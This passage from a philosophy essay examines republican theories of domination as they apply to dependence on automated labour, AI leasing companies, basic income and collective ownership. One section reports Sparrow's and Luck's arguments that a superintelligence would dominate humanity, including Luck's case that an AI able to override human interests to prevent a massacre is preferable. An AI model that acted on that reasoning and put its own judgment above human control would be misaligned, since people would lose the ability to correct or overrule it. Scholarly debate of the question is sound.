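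Lovett once accepted that even apartheid might have stopped being domination, though not oppression, if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. Arnold and Harris reply that a rule such as "expel minority students" can hardly remove domination, an injustice that republicans consider central to politics. Lovett's later view is easier to accept, since it holds that any suitable public limit on power reduces domination to some degree.

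Pettit's demand for control is difficult to meet in a large state, where no single voter controls anything. He could ask for a fair share of control instead, but then one has to decide what is fair before saying who dominates whom. The third view needs an account of people's interests, and people disagree about what those are. Lovett also worries that, if power is arbitrary whenever it fails to serve the common good, "domination" just means bad government.

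### Whether a system can dominate

Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, whether individuals or groups organised well enough to act together. Lovett writes that "to be dominated is to have a master", so on this view a storm that ruins the harvest does not dominate anyone.

Some American workers in the 1880s had a complaint that does not fit this rule. They could leave any particular employer, but a few people owned the land and tools, so "the worker cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master", as a writer in the *Journal of United Labor* put it. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who calls these workers labour republicans, argues in *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013) that today's republican theorists lack an adequate idea of this *structural domination*.

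Gourevitch compares these workers to enslaved people in Rome. A Roman slave owner relied on other citizens to catch runaways and defend the law, so an enslaved person had many masters. By this reasoning, the workers' masters are all the owners of productive property who are ready to defend its existing distribution.

William Clare Roberts, who reads Marx as a radical republican, thinks market forces themselves dominate people, so domination does not need a master. A producer must make whatever is most profitable or lose the business to someone who does. Nobody can contest the market either, because a rival who offers something cheaper is only taking part in it. In *Dismantling Domination*, a Truthout interview with Polychroniou, Roberts says Marx saw economic inequality as a consequence and breeding ground of domination, not as the main problem. He adds that the market's impersonal domination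 transforms the other forms of domination people experience.

*Up Close and Personal* argues that employers themselves dominate workers. If everyone who helps sustain the property system counted as a master, so would a worker who believes in property law, and the category would be too broad to be useful. The paper also denies that the market leaves employers no choice. A factory owner who keeps a plant open at a lower profit still lives well, whereas a traveller who refuses to hand a highwayman his money risks being killed. Market pressure also does not make owners harass their staff.

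The philosopher Rafeeq Hasan calls this the *facilitation view*, because it holds that social structures help people dominate others but do not themselves dominate. Someone who accepts it can still want to change the distribution of property, since that distribution forces workers to depend on employers.

Hasan objects that the facilitation view leaves no essential difference between a slave owner and a street robber. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slave owner. He has power over his victim for a few minutes, but law and custom still treat him as property, so Gädeke denies that he dominates the owner. Hackers who seized the clinic's machines for an afternoon would be like this robber. The company is closer to the slave owner in one respect, because the law upholds its right to withhold the codes. But Blunt warns against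 requiring official backing for domination, because people in illegal debt bondage would then not count as dominated.

### When everyone dominates everyone

If being able to interfere with someone were enough to dominate them, domination would be everywhere, and nobody could reasonably complain of it. A strong person could overpower most neighbours, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. The political scientist Keith Dowding adds that for any person, some group of others could always stop them from doing what they want.

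One answer is to ask what people could do without risking punishment. A technician who would go to prison for unplugging a patient's ventilator can physically do it, but not with impunity. Lovett answers Dowding by distinguishing *latent teams*, which have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to, from groups that could conceivably form. A class of students could chase out their professor, but no student expects the others to join in. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet faces a latent team, because the diners and staff all expect one another to help remove him.

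### Four ways to depend on machines

The theories mostly agree about a single private supplier and disagree about the other ways people might depend on automated labour. For the third row of the table, suppose an unelected government pays everyone the same income under a fixed law that independent courts enforce.

| Who runs the automated labour | Lovett's rules | Pettit's control | Arnold's interests | Roberts's market |
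|---|---|---|---|---|
| One private owner, free to refuse renewal | Domination | Domination | Domination | Domination, partly by the market |
| Many competing suppliers | None, unless they can act together | None, unless they can act together | Domination, if all must make the same harmful demand | Domination by the market |
| A state that pays everyone | Little | Domination | Depends on what the law protects | Domination, if officials can act on a whim |
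| Nobody in particular | None | None | None | Domination by the market |

When many suppliers compete, the dispute is about whether someone can depend on a group without depending on any one member. If five equally good lessors serve the town, it can leave any one of them at no cost, but doing without all five would still cost at least $35 million a year. Pettit has argued that in a well-functioning labour market no worker is at the mercy of a particular master, and the same argument applies to towns and lessors.

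Arnold, in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, replies that competition only prevents an employer from demanding what the others don't. If just one lessor insisted on silence about a death, it would lose the town's business, but if all five insisted on recording patients' conversations to train their models, the town would have to accept.

Dependence on a group is not enough for domination. If it were, bakers would dominate shoppers, because every baker charges for bread. Arnold therefore adds that competition forces employers to act against workers' interests, for example by holding down wages and speeding up work. This is less convincing for suppliers and customers, because competition between suppliers also tends to lower prices, and the recordings might improve the patients' care. If the five lessors all refused to serve any town that had quarrelled with one of them, they would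 be a latent team, and the town would in effect have a single supplier again.

Lovett and Pettit disagree about whether good rules are enough to prevent domination when the state provides everyone's income. Under Lovett's 2010 account, people who receive a fixed payment from an autocrat may have little to complain of if the rules are reliable, which requires courts that can stop the autocrat from repealing the law. That makes Lovett's condition harder to satisfy than it looks, though it is still easier than Pettit's, which the state could meet only by giving people control over what it does. Oil-funded autocracies tend to last longer than other autocracies, which suggests that such control would be hard to win from a state that did not need its people's work.

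The final case is an economy of thousands of small automated firms, each with many small shareholders and none with any power over prices. Data centres gradually outbid farms for land until the townspeople can no longer afford bread. Nobody has threatened them, and nobody could have decided otherwise for the whole economy. On an agent-based theory, they are victims of misfortune, or perhaps of injustice, but they are not dominated. On Roberts's reading of Marx, they are. Unlike a storm, this economy rests on laws of property and contract that people made.

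The facilitation view works less well here than it does for wage labour. *Up Close and Personal* holds that structures are bad because they push people into the power of an employer, but this economy may have no employer or sole supplier to hold that power. Defenders of the view would have to identify an agent, such as an unaccountable legislature that could change the property laws, or accept that the harm is serious but isn't domination.

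Automated management raises the same question. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will, although they may transmit the will of their creators. In some warehouses, algorithms already set workloads and cut the hours of slow workers, who usually cannot appeal. An employer chose to use that software, so an agent-based theory can hold the employer responsible. In an economy that nobody directed, people would not have to flatter or fear anyone, which is a real improvement on the leased town, but they would have no one to appeal to.

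### A kind superintelligence

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. AI researchers often hope to build a system that is far cleverer than people and cares about them. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had said that, if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replied that benevolence is not enough, because the machine could still interfere in people's choices whenever it liked. It might consult people first, but they could not overthrow it if they disagreed.

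Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, applies this argument to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in people's choices, might consult them, and could not be overthrown. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. If domination is a good reason to hope that a friendly superintelligence never exists, it seems an equally good reason to hope that God does not. Luck thinks people who want God to exist should reject the premise that we should want to be completely free.

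Luck then compares two futures in which a corrupted humanity decides to wipe out or subdue other civilisations to protect its luxury. A superintelligence that can never act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can act against them prevents it. The second dominates people but is plainly the better machine. Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as still allows someone to step in when that is right. Parents have this kind of power over children, although Luck grants that adults are not children.

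Luck agrees with Sparrow's main claim that a superintelligence would dominate us, and denies only that this must be bad. The example of the two futures shows that someone should be able to stop a massacre, but police who answer to a court can have that power without becoming anyone's master. Luck's defence also applies only to an agent that is all-knowing and perfectly good. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be such an agent, and a leasing company is not one.

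Sparrow and Luck are concerned with superior capability, which is different from economic dependence. A superintelligence could dominate farmers who had never used it and who grew all their own food. But the leasing company needs no special intelligence, because it can get its way by withholding codes for fairly simple tractors.

The two problems call for different remedies. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by limiting an official's mandate. This works for central banks partly because legislators can change their mandates and sometimes do. If people cannot in practice override a system that outthinks them, a legal right to do so does little to protect them. Economic dependence is easier to remedy. A second supplier or a reserve of trained nurses would reduce the company's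 power over the town, but neither would help against a machine that could outwit everyone involved.

But dependence can make a legal right to override just as empty, since the council is unlikely to cancel the lease if doing so would close the clinic the next day. A capable AI system that people also depended on would pose both problems.

### What a basic income can and cannot do

Many republicans favour a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Pettit and Lovett both support one because workers who can afford to leave have less reason to fear an employer. Recipients also don't have to prove to an official that they deserve it. Lovett would like the constitution to protect the payment.

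Drugge (2025), in *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?*, doubts that a basic income would help every worker. People judge how bad it would be to lose a job partly by how far their income would fall, because their rent and habits match their present wage. In 2022, a single Danish worker without children who had earned two thirds of the average wage kept 78% of their previous income after two months out of work, compared with an average of 65% across the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

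Arnold considers a basic income of about $15,000 a year. Ignoring taxes, someone who received that and earned a $40,000 wage would lose 73% of her income if she lost her job. If the basic income had replaced unemployment insurance, she might therefore fear her employer more than before. Casual workers who do not qualify for insurance would gain from the change, as would anyone who could not count on officials to pay it. For these reasons, Drugge thinks the case for a basic income is weaker where public administration is honest and jobs are plentiful.

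Arnold objects more generally that most people want to live well and do useful work, not merely to get by, so they would still need the owners of land, tools and workplaces. Owners could also still threaten governments by moving their investments abroad.

These writers are concerned with workers who might want to leave an employer. In an economy where machines do most of the work, people depend on those machines mainly as customers. A basic income lets one worker quit and still buy food, because the farms and lorries keep running without her, but it does not let everyone stop depending on the farms and lorries. Money is a claim on goods and services, so its value depends on the machines that produce them.

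Suppose the company stops the machines and the leased town's output falls to $45 million. If the residents still have $80 million to spend and can buy nothing from outside, prices will rise by about 78%. A payment of $15,000 will then buy only what about $8,400 bought before. Doubling the payment would not help, because there would be no more food to buy. One resident might escape by moving to a smallholding, but the whole town could not do so without enough land, tools and people who knew how to farm.

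### Rights, ownership and votes

Enforceable rights can protect people who cannot leave. A law might forbid any supplier to cut off a clinic without a year's notice, and let patients go straight to a judge. Such a law would address much of Lovett's concern about arbitrary power without reducing the town's need for the machines. It would work only if the authorities could keep the clinic running when the supplier disobeyed.

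It also matters who writes the rules. Lovett describes a ruling group that agrees to have its privileges written down and impartially enforced, since the rules will favour it. AI companies might likewise welcome a detailed law that allowed everything they already do. The townspeople would be better off knowing what the company could do to them, but by Pettit's standard they would still be dominated.

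The labour republicans wanted workers to own their workplaces together. That would do little for a town whose farms have almost no workers, since a handful of technicians would own everyone's food supply. The members of the cooperative would have to be the people who depend on the machines. If the townspeople owned their tractors this way, no lessor could refuse to renew a lease. They would still depend on whoever supplied the codes, so the cooperative would need to own or control those too.

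Under collective ownership, a majority might dominate a minority. Suppose a town of 10,000 votes to save money by withdrawing its nursing robots from a valley where 300 people live. Each of the 300 has the same share and the same vote as everyone else in the town, but they have lost their care. They need rights that the majority cannot override, and preferably another source of nursing. A cooperative would have to treat its members better if they could leave with their share of the machines, although a small group might find its share of a hospital hard to use.

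Democratic control comes closest to meeting Pettit's standard, because it gives people a say over a power they cannot escape. It is also the only one of these remedies that could do much about an economy nobody directs. Breaking up companies would not help, since no company is in charge, and a basic income would buy less as data centres outbid farms for land. A government could reserve land for food or tax the data centres. But it would need the power to direct the automated economy to do so, and if voters and courts later lost control of the government, it would become the master of people who previously had none.
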